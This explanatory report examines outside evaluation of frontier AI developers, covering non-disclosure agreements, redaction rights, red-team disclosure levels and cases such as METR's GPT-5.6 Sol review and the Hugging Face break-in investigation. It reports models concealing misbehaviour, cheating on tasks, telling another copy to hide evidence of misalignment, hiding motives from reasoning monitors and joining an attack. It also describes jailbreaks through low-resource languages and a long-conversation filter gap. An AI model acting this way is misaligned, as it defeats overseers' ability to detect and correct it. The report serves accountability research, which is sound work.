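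Insurers could provide another check. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers might charge less to companies that pass credible outside assessments. An insurer loses money if an assessor understates a risk, so it has a direct interest in accuracy that neither the developer nor the assessor shares. But harm from AI could be so large and widespread that insurers could not easily price it, and Koivula and Tlaie think strong liability laws would also be necessary.

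### What the rules require

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised on 29 September 2026 to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and TVN24 reports that it has no mechanism for enforcing the companies' promises. OpenAI chose the four partners in the pilot that it presented as fulfilling the accord, so in practice the accord has left the choice to the developer.

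About a month after the signing, scientists from 34 countries responded with an open letter that called voluntary commitments insufficient. They want a new institution to set common standards for safeguards and keep a register of serious incidents. It could also appoint evaluators, although the proposal is mainly meant to contain dangerous models and supervise their developers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign because he regards the recent incidents mostly as engineering errors.

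The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Koivula and Tlaie note that it requires independent assessments in some situations. But companies choose whether to sign the code. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Reuters that the AI Act is sufficient to manage the risks of uncontrolled AI systems, which suggests that she sees no urgent need for a stricter rule.

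In California, two 2025 bills addressed who may act as a tester. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed letting the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Either could help exclude incompetent or openly conflicted auditors. But if developers may pick anyone on an approved list, lenient auditors on it will still have an advantage. NPR found in September 2026 that no law required outside evaluation, so even a strict rule about evaluators' independence would have applied only to developers that chose to use outside evaluators.

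### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could adapt the Gujarat experiment to AI. They would first need to know what the testers ought to find, so they could retrain copies of a model to each contain 10 planted faults, such as a readiness to answer forbidden questions in an unusual notation. The testers would not know what the faults were or how many there were.

Suppose 12 evaluators each tested four such copies with the same hours and tools. The developer would pay the fee for two copies, and a central pool would pay the same amount for the other two. For one copy in each pair, the evaluator would be guaranteed access to the developer's next model whatever it reported, while for the other, the developer would decide whether to grant that access. The researchers would assign the copies at random and collect the testers' logs before anyone drafted a report, so that they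 could distinguish faults the testers missed from faults the testers found but left out.

The design gives 480 chances to report a fault, 240 under each kind of payment. If the chances were independent, about 80 under each would usually be enough to detect a fall in reporting from 80% to 60%. But a skilled team will find more of the faults in every copy, so the chances would not be fully independent and the researchers would need all 240. Comparing the same evaluator's reports under both kinds of payment, as Duflo and colleagues did with audit firms, would keep differences in skill from distorting the result.

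Testing the effect of selection would require a second stage, in which several developers read all 12 evaluators' reports and choose whom to hire for another round. If they tended to choose evaluators that had reported fewer of the planted faults, selection would bias the public record even if payment and access had no effect.

The developers and evaluators would know they were in an experiment and might behave better than usual, so a small effect would not prove that real contracts are harmless. Friendships and shareholdings would be hard to assign at random, although researchers could record them and look for a pattern. A large effect would be much easier to interpret. If the same evaluators reported fewer planted faults when the developer paid, a pooled fund would address the cause directly. If they reported fewer only when their future access was uncertain, developers would need to guarantee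 that access in advance, whoever paid the evaluators.

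## What non-disclosure agreements stop testers from saying

Outsiders who test unreleased models usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), so a tester who finds a serious fault may need the developer's permission to tell anyone about it. Critics argue that developers can use these contracts to hide unfavorable findings. There is good evidence that NDAs have given developers this power, but much less evidence about how often they use it.

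### What the clauses do

An NDA defines which information is confidential, and for an unreleased model that can be nearly everything about it. In February 2026, METR described an internal policy that shows how much secrecy an evaluator may accept. METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity. The most restricted level covers unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR will test them and which company made them. Staff refer to such a model by a codename like "playful-panda", and are warned that even confirming that METR has no access to something can give information away.

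METR also tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to being able to do a certain task. This precaution is sensible because a careless answer could break a contract, but it also means that some of the best-informed people in the field must rely only on public information when they discuss it publicly.

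A second clause gives the developer rights over drafts. A right of review lets it read a report before publication and ask for changes, and a right of approval lets it stop publication. In 2025 OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey that evaluators who tested a released model independently could publish without its permission, but that results from red teaming before release were under an NDA or needed prior approval. OpenAI also had the final say over what appeared in its system cards, although it showed evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said in the same survey that it preferred not to name its evaluators.

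A developer with a right of redaction has less power than one with a right of approval, because it can remove passages but cannot block the rest of the report. The effect depends on the grounds on which the developer may redact and on whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing. For example, if redactions are secret and a report does not mention how a model behaved during training, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator never examined the training, examined it and found nothing, or found something that the developer removed.

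The contract should also state how long the secrecy lasts. In 2023, OpenAI warned applicants to its network of outside red teamers that projects were often subject to NDAs or might remain confidential indefinitely. NDAs commonly make an exception for facts that become public by other means, and METR has been able to publish freely on that basis. But the exception does not cover a fault that only the developer and the testers know about.

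A developer can sue a tester who breaks an NDA, but losing access to the next model may be a bigger threat, and the developer can refuse that access without going to court. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### How a trade secret can block a conclusion about risk

A non-disclosure agreement cannot easily protect a company's secrets and still let testers publish their conclusions, because a conclusion may reveal a secret or make no sense without it.

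In the invented exercise from earlier sections, 8 of 20 prompts drew a forbidden answer. Suppose the testers ask why, and an engineer explains that the chatbot's safety filter reads only the first part of each conversation because reading all of it would cost too much. The testers conclude that anyone can defeat the filter by talking for long enough. The developer can fairly claim that the filter's design is confidential, since a rival could copy it and a criminal could exploit it. A competent reader could work out the design from the conclusion alone, so if the contract forbids the testers to reveal confidential information without consent, the developer can stop them from publishing the conclusion without misusing the clause.

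After release, the testers might be able to repeat the 20 prompts on the public chatbot and publish the results. Readers would then know that 8 of them work, but they might assume that the developer only had to block those 8. They would not learn that the filter fails in every long conversation.

A person who knew about past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

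An outsider can partly remedy this by reading the withheld text and telling the public whether it matters. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 after reading the unredacted version. It assessed Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including how much the company had removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. The version METR read included five passages missing from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers still had to trust METR, but no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word alone.

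### METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol

The clearest public account of a tester's non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is in METR's June 2026 post evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the text for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not have approval over conclusions about safety or risk. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or led to any other change it considered problematic. But it added that OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, or as accountability they could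 rely on METR to provide.

The contract and the informal understanding differ most when the results are bad. An understanding depends on the goodwill of the people who reached it, and a company has the strongest reason to rely on its legal rights when a report could delay a release or lower its share price.

OpenAI could have used this right to block any METR conclusion that depended on benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents that OpenAI had shared and that were still private. In some of those incidents, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR's estimate of the length of task that the model could complete half the time was less exposed, because outsiders could run similar tests on the released model. That estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success,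 so METR did not consider either figure robust.

The published report contained several unflattering findings, including that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour and cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. OpenAI's approval of these passages is some evidence that it kept to the informal understanding. But METR's main conclusion suited the company. METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it had reached the most serious level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI would have approved the opposite conclusion.

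### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI had also required approval of METR's report on GPT-5 in August 2025. METR noted then that this was not true of any other report on its website. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what the published version left out:

- details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August.

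Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought the review was reasonable for a document that METR did not present as formal oversight. The missing extracts would still have been useful to other researchers, who might have interpreted the model's reasoning differently. METR could describe the gaps, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing.

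OpenAI imposed stricter terms when METR and Redwood Research tested its system for monitoring AI agents in July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

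For its Frontier Risk Report on four developers, METR gave each company a private report, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This process prevents a company from editing the argument, but a company can still weaken a conclusion by refusing to let METR disclose the facts behind it.

Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR gave the evaluator more freedom. Anthropic told Reuters that it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, although it can require narrowly defined redactions. These cover areas such as customers' data, legally privileged information and some details of the models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can challenge a redaction in public, but it may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

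Apollo Research will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. Each will set out the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also reports that Apollo can publish independent conclusions, while OpenAI can limit how much of the supporting evidence is public.

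Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two days during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's records, it can report the gap, subject to redactions. If it has only the engineer's word, it must ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

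The attestation rule is reasonable in that the engineer may have misremembered or heard the story secondhand, and a careful evaluator would want confirmation in any case. But the rule also gives OpenAI control over information that rarely appears in records, such as whether a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting. Readers who learn that OpenAI declined an attestation also cannot tell whether the claim was false or merely embarrassing.

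The table compares the terms for the main arrangements.

| Evaluation | Who decides on publication | What the developer can keep out | Can the evaluator tell readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI must approve | Anything that depends on non-public information | METR described the GPT-5 redactions |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Both sides agreed to a broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
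| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Anthropic must approve | Whatever it does not approve | Not stated |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | METR | Customers' data, privileged information, some architecture details | Yes, and METR can challenge redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence, and staff accounts that nobody has confirmed | Yes, including a refusal to attest |

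Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. Some variation is reasonable, because an assessor who reads source code needs different rules from one who reads test transcripts. But when the terms vary, readers have to check them for each evaluation before they can tell why an assessor didn't mention a subject.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two anonymous sources, who were familiar with the discussions, said that both companies were still asking for strict editorial control as late as 5 October.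 According to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

The companies were worried that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the negotiators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and prohibiting evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the company's consent.

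Anthropic replied that the claim about significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and decisions about what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while establishing a working relationship with them. On 15 October, a few days after the report, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, the terms of which are consistent with what the company had told Reuters.

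OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Two of its agreements from earlier in the year appear to conflict with this. Its staff had to approve METR's whole post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions to their summary of the monitoring review. OpenAI may have been describing the terms it meant to offer from then on, and its later agreement with Apollo fits that description better.

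### What developers are known to have removed

Besides the GPT-5 passages, the best-documented removals are from the report METR and Redwood published in August 2026 on the break-in at Hugging Face. Reuters found that OpenAI had redacted non-public information from it. The two nonprofits stood by their findings. They said they had also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

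Changing a report's emphasis can matter even if every fact stays in. Most journalists and officials read only the summary of a long report, so a finding that moves from the summary to a later page may reach few of them. METR and Redwood also acknowledged that they made some drafting, editing and redaction decisions partly to avoid deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. This is evidence that they restrained themselves, which an NDA may encourage but does not require.

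There is also evidence that evaluators can publish severe criticism after signing such agreements. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review. METR stated in the executive summary that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

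None of these accounts describes a developer blocking a conclusion about risk, and the documented removals are mostly of supporting detail. But the accounts come from evaluators bound by the contracts, and if a contract also barred an evaluator from mentioning a blocked conclusion, there would be no public record of it. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly reassuring about METR's work at Anthropic, where METR can object in public, but much less so about the monitoring review at OpenAI, where the evaluators could not independently disclose a redaction.

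METR's specific denials deserve more weight than a general absence of complaints. For example, METR said that OpenAI's review changed no conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, and people at both organisations would have known if that was false.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Developers' employees also owe them confidentiality, and evaluators depend on these employees for much of what they learn. About a week before 8 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

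Korbak and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

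Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked OpenAI's intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said the company fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. Like Balesni, she considers the dismissals a warning to staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups.

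OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described in a public letter. The company told NPR that the employees had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

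OpenAI's statements suggest that contact with an evaluator was only part of the problem. The dispute is over whether that contact broke a reasonable rule and whether OpenAI used the rule as a pretext. The public evidence cannot settle either question because OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings. METR's silence doesn't settle them either, because its confidentiality policy covers its relationships with AI companies and it might have declined to comment whichever account was true.

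In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz largely sides with the employees because of OpenAI's record, but he accepts that the company could have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself. He expects the dismissals to make other employees more cautious, even if OpenAI was justified. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

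Clear rules would matter a great deal to Apollo because its staff interviews are useful only if employees answer frankly. Employees who don't know which answers are permitted have good reason to say little, and a redaction clause can't recover what they never told the evaluator.

### Individual contractors and hired red teamers

METR and Apollo can negotiate their terms of access and publish notes about them. An individual contractor hired to write attacks for a few weeks has less bargaining power, because the developer can replace one contractor more easily than a well-known organisation. The contractor may also be unable to afford a lawyer. Someone hired through a staffing company may owe confidentiality to both that company and the developer.

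There is little first-hand evidence about what these testers sign. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had paid private consultants for some work and that payment did not depend on their findings. This removes one incentive to report good news but leaves open what the consultants may say afterwards. In its 2023 invitation, OpenAI warned that projects might stay confidential indefinitely. That is more informative, though it describes possible terms rather than a particular contract. Contractors cannot easily provide the missing evidence, because an NDA may forbid them to reveal its terms.

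The best-known harsh penalty for speaking out involves employees, not testers. In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to give up either the right to criticise the company or shares they had already earned. Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين* relayed that report and the company's response. At least one former employee said that refusing to sign away that right had cost them shares worth several times their family's net worth. OpenAI then told former staff that it had not cancelled any such shares and would not. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise in return. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision.

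A hired red teamer normally has no such shares to lose. The episode still shows that a company can threaten a very large penalty without ever imposing it, and that public attention can lead a company to change its contracts.

Some laws limit what an NDA can achieve. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people, including employees, contractors and consultants, who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But it protects them only from liability under trade secret law, and it does not cover disclosures to the press. A dangerous fault in an AI model may not break any law, so the Act may not protect a tester who reports one.

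California's SB 53, passed in 2025, prohibits developers of the most advanced AI models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. It protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents, so an outside red teamer on a short contract may well not be covered.

### Would developers give access without NDAs?

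Developers' best defence of these agreements is that nobody would show outsiders an unreleased model or an internal incident report without a promise of secrecy. METR largely agrees. In its note on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it was valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and very reasonable for them to check reports for accidental leaks. It supported trying this kind of evaluation before adding the demands of a formal oversight relationship.

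Without an NDA, evaluators can often test only the released product, though OpenAI lets them publish those results freely. METR learned more under its NDA because it could read the model's unedited reasoning and heard about internal incidents that no test of the public version would have shown. Even though OpenAI could block some conclusions, readers probably learned more than they would have from a test without an NDA.

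This is a good argument for keeping certain facts secret, but a weaker one for letting developers control reports. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access and gave up its veto in the same agreement, so at least one developer was willing to open its systems without a right to approve the report. This example is not conclusive, because Anthropic already knew METR well and still asks for the right to approve newer evaluators' reports. A developer might reasonably want that protection when first working with a firm, though a right to redact specific secrets would meet most of that need.

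Developers can also protect secrets without restricting what a report contains. In the monitoring review, OpenAI had staff accompany the two researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the premises. These measures reduce the risk that someone will copy a file, although an escort may discourage employees from talking. Even with them in place, OpenAI limited the public report to a broad summary.

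The defence of non-disclosure agreements is weakest when they forbid evaluators to mention redactions. Telling readers that a passage about training has been removed would rarely help a rival, and it would keep readers from assuming that the evaluator found no problems there. If even the subject of the passage is sensitive, the evaluator could say that the developer removed something relevant to the conclusion.

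## What outsiders cannot check without the raw test data

Testers who are free to publish must still decide how much of their evidence to release. The public often sees only a summary of a red-team test, perhaps a single percentage, while the developer or the testers keep the raw data. Without that data, readers can check very little of the summary, though it may be accurate.

### Six levels of disclosure

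The table sorts what a developer or tester might publish about a test into six levels, from least to most.

| What readers get | What they can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that testing took place | Only that the developer made the claim | That the test was serious, and all of its results |
| A headline rate | Whether the figure has changed since the last report | What the figure counts, and how many attempts lie behind it |
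| A rate with the method and attempt counts | The arithmetic, the margin of error, and whether two results are comparable | That the testers scored the answers correctly |
| Sample transcripts | What the faults look like and how serious they are | That the samples are genuine and typical |
| Full logs | The scoring, the choice of examples, and what the testers never tried | That the logs are complete and genuine |
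| Access to rerun the test | Whether the result recurs, and whether close variants work | That the system is the version the developer tested |

How much a developer needs to publish depends on what it claims. One genuine transcript is enough to prove that a chatbot can give a forbidden answer. To show that such answers are rare, the developer has to publish the counts, because nobody can judge rarity from examples. If it claims that testers searched thoroughly and found nothing, readers need the full logs. They might see, for example, that the testers used only English prompts, which they could not learn from a percentage.

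Readers also need the full logs to find scoring mistakes in both directions. In the invented exercise from earlier sections, the testers marked 10 answers as forbidden and 190 as acceptable. A reader with transcripts of only the 10 could dispute whether those answers were harmful, but would need the other 190 to check whether the testers had missed any harmful ones.

Access to rerun a test is very valuable for a released product, but it doesn't replace the logs. An outsider without the original prompts and settings is running a new test, so a different result proves little about the old one. Some events, including the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, cannot be repeated.

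### 5% or 40%?

The attack success rate in the invented exercise is 5% if the testers count attempts (10 of 200) and 40% if they count prompts (8 of 20). Both figures are correct, and a developer could publish either as "the attack success rate".

The two rates measure different risks. The 5% figure is an estimate of how often a single try with one of these prompts succeeds. The 40% figure is the share of the prompts that worked at least once in 10 tries, and a determined criminal would probably try that many times.

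The share of prompts that work also depends on how many times the testers tried each one. Suppose that six of the eight successful prompts worked once in 10 tries and the other two worked twice. If the testers had tried every prompt only once, they could have expected 6 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1 success, and would have reported that about 5% of prompts worked instead of 40%.

Readers who see only the percentages can draw false conclusions. Two companies may report 5% and 40% even though their models resist attack equally well. A single company could report 40% in spring and 5% in autumn because it switched from counting prompts to counting attempts, and readers would credit it with a large improvement.

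The uncertainty in a 5% success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt is independent, 10 successes in 200 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 9%, while 1 in 20 is compatible with about 1% to 24%. Repeated tries of one prompt are not fully independent, so the uncertainty is larger in both cases.

Testers can also change a success rate by discarding prompts before the count begins. Suppose they draft 100 prompts, try them briefly and keep the 20 that look most promising. If 8 of those 20 succeed, the rate is 40%, but if the other 80 would all have failed, the rate for all 100 is 8%. Readers would have to know about the discarded drafts to choose between the two figures.

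Scoring rules can matter even more. For example, METR got two very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol by counting cheating as failure in one and as success in the other.

A developer could prevent most of these misunderstandings by stating how the testers chose the 20 prompts, that they tried each one 10 times, that 10 of the 200 attempts succeeded, and that 8 prompts worked at least once. None of this would help a criminal or a rival, so developers have little excuse for leaving it out.

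### How much developers publish about their tests

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent measure of developers' openness, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a type of information that a company could disclose. University researchers have compiled the index annually since 2023. The average score was 40.7 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

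About nine of the indicators concern tests of the model. Three of these cover whether a company has published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of capabilities, risks or mitigations. Most of the indicators concern other subjects, such as training data, computing power and the use of models after release.

Wan and colleagues found that developers run many kinds of tests on their main models, but often reveal too little about their methods for anyone else to reproduce the results. Only some developers let third parties assess a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it was trained on. None of the study's 100 indicators requires complete test logs, so a company could get full marks without publishing them.

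The fall from 58 to 40.7 is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others stricter, and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves, including Anthropic. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which still used the 2025 edition in October 2026, also advises care with the comparison.

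Some of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025. The low marks for reproducibility are more useful than the decline for judging red-team claims, and they don't depend on comparing years.

A newer review, published in 2026 by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, covers a different subject. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review draws on more than 150 documents to assess how 13 developers report the use and effects of their models after release, including incidents.

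### The US government study that nobody published

Governments can withhold test results too. Humane Intelligence ran a red-team exercise with a US government partner at the CAMLIS conference in October 2024, but the resulting report was never published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the exercise as part of a programme of the US standards institute NIST, and reports that the testers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of the systems they attacked. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant confirmed that the team had written up the vulnerabilities and the attacks it used, and that the report was never published.

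The reason for withholding the findings is less certain. Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that it was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been very difficult under President Biden as well. One participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity. NIST and its parent department, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment, so the political explanation is based on unnamed sources.

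The published total is 139 successes, but readers don't know how many attempts the teams made, how the successes were divided among the four owners' systems, or how serious they were. If 130 of them worked against one product, its customers would have a strong reason to worry, and the other owners' customers would have much less.

The Decoder reports that testers could get Meta's Llama model to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Anyone can download Llama and try this, but an outsider who failed would not know whether Meta had fixed the fault or the testers had used a different version or better prompts.

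In the organisers' own paper, Kennedy and colleagues call the results of the CAMLIS exercise scientifically significant but describe only its design and targets. Even the number of testers is unclear. The Decoder reports about 40 researchers at the event, while according to the paper, the organisers chose the red team from 30 high scorers.

Readers could easily mistake NIST's November 2025 report on its wider programme for the missing one. That report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), describes how NIST tested seven applications in its film, meal and travel scenarios, not the office products that the teams attacked at CAMLIS.

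Representatives of the companies whose systems were tested attended the CAMLIS exercise, so those companies could learn about the faults directly. The lack of raw test data most disadvantaged other developers, whose systems might have had the same weaknesses, and customers, who could not ask whether the companies had repaired the faults.

### What METR took on trust in 2025

An outside reviewer can see much more than the public and still lack the data to check an important claim. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

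Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, an internal review by another Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests and written answers to questions. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) identifies several claims that METR could not verify for itself.

Anthropic's argument depended partly on how much more powerful Opus 4 was likely to be than earlier models. The company shared an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. It later explained more about the calculation, but METR could not directly verify the figures.

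Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out, and then clean reasoning is weak evidence of good behaviour. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not done this to Opus 4. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

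Nobody has suggested that the first answer was dishonest. Anthropic corrected it and let METR describe the correction, which is to the company's credit. But the mistake was discovered only because an outsider asked for more than a summary, and METR could not have found it alone.

To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen what the company had written. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview could reveal a careless error in that person's field, but it would probably not expose a company that set out to mislead.

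The public could check less than METR could. METR published its list of assumptions but was not allowed to publish Anthropic's answers. One of METR's main criticisms, that Opus 4 might hide bad motives without ever writing them down, relied partly on those answers, so readers had to trust METR's account of what Anthropic said about the training.

Anthropic marked each place where it had removed text. METR confirmed that the marks were accurate, so readers at least knew which arguments had gaps. METR judged that only two of the removed items mattered to its own assessment: the compute estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in general terms what it had withheld about both.

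METR's 2026 report on four developers gave readers less help. The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, but readers who would have judged differently could not tell where the other redactions were.

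### The evidence in the Hugging Face investigation

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI gave outsiders far more raw data than METR had received in 2025. METR and Redwood's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), shows how hard it can be to get a complete record and then read it.

OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days at the end of July 2026 and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded what one AI agent had done and how it had reasoned. The investigators wrote a report and raised questions about how the company had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. They still had the same transcripts, and they noted in their second report that the selection was incomplete.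 On their last visit, in mid-August, they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they had already seen, bringing the total to about 1,300.

The later set was larger, and it also let the investigators work out what share of the agents had taken part in the attack. They could not do this with the early transcripts, because OpenAI had chosen those for containing signs of the attack. For the last visit, the company searched for every agent that had used the message board at the centre of the incident, whatever else it had done. The investigators concluded that about 700 of these roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

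The fuller data also let the investigators correct mistakes. They had taken a recurring word in the agents' messages for the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They write that each extra visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. If they had published after two days, the report would have been less accurate, even though they were competent and honest.

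The three could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could check whether the transcripts were nearly complete, because OpenAI had given them a separate copy of the messages that the agents exchanged. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. The set contained a little over 90% of the activity itself, because most of the transcripts were missing small parts. A reader with only a summary or a few excerpts could not have made this check.

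At least 7% of the transcripts also contained some false entries. Those the investigators noticed were small and easy to recognise, but Wijk and colleagues do not rule out that they missed subtler ones. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, and OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct the times. The investigators estimated them instead.

They had extensive logs but could not test their conclusions by rerunning anything on the main model. OpenAI did not make it available to them, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

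Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators left most of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, using free credits from OpenAI that the investigators valued at about $400,000. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could not check all of it thoroughly and expected that some errors remained.

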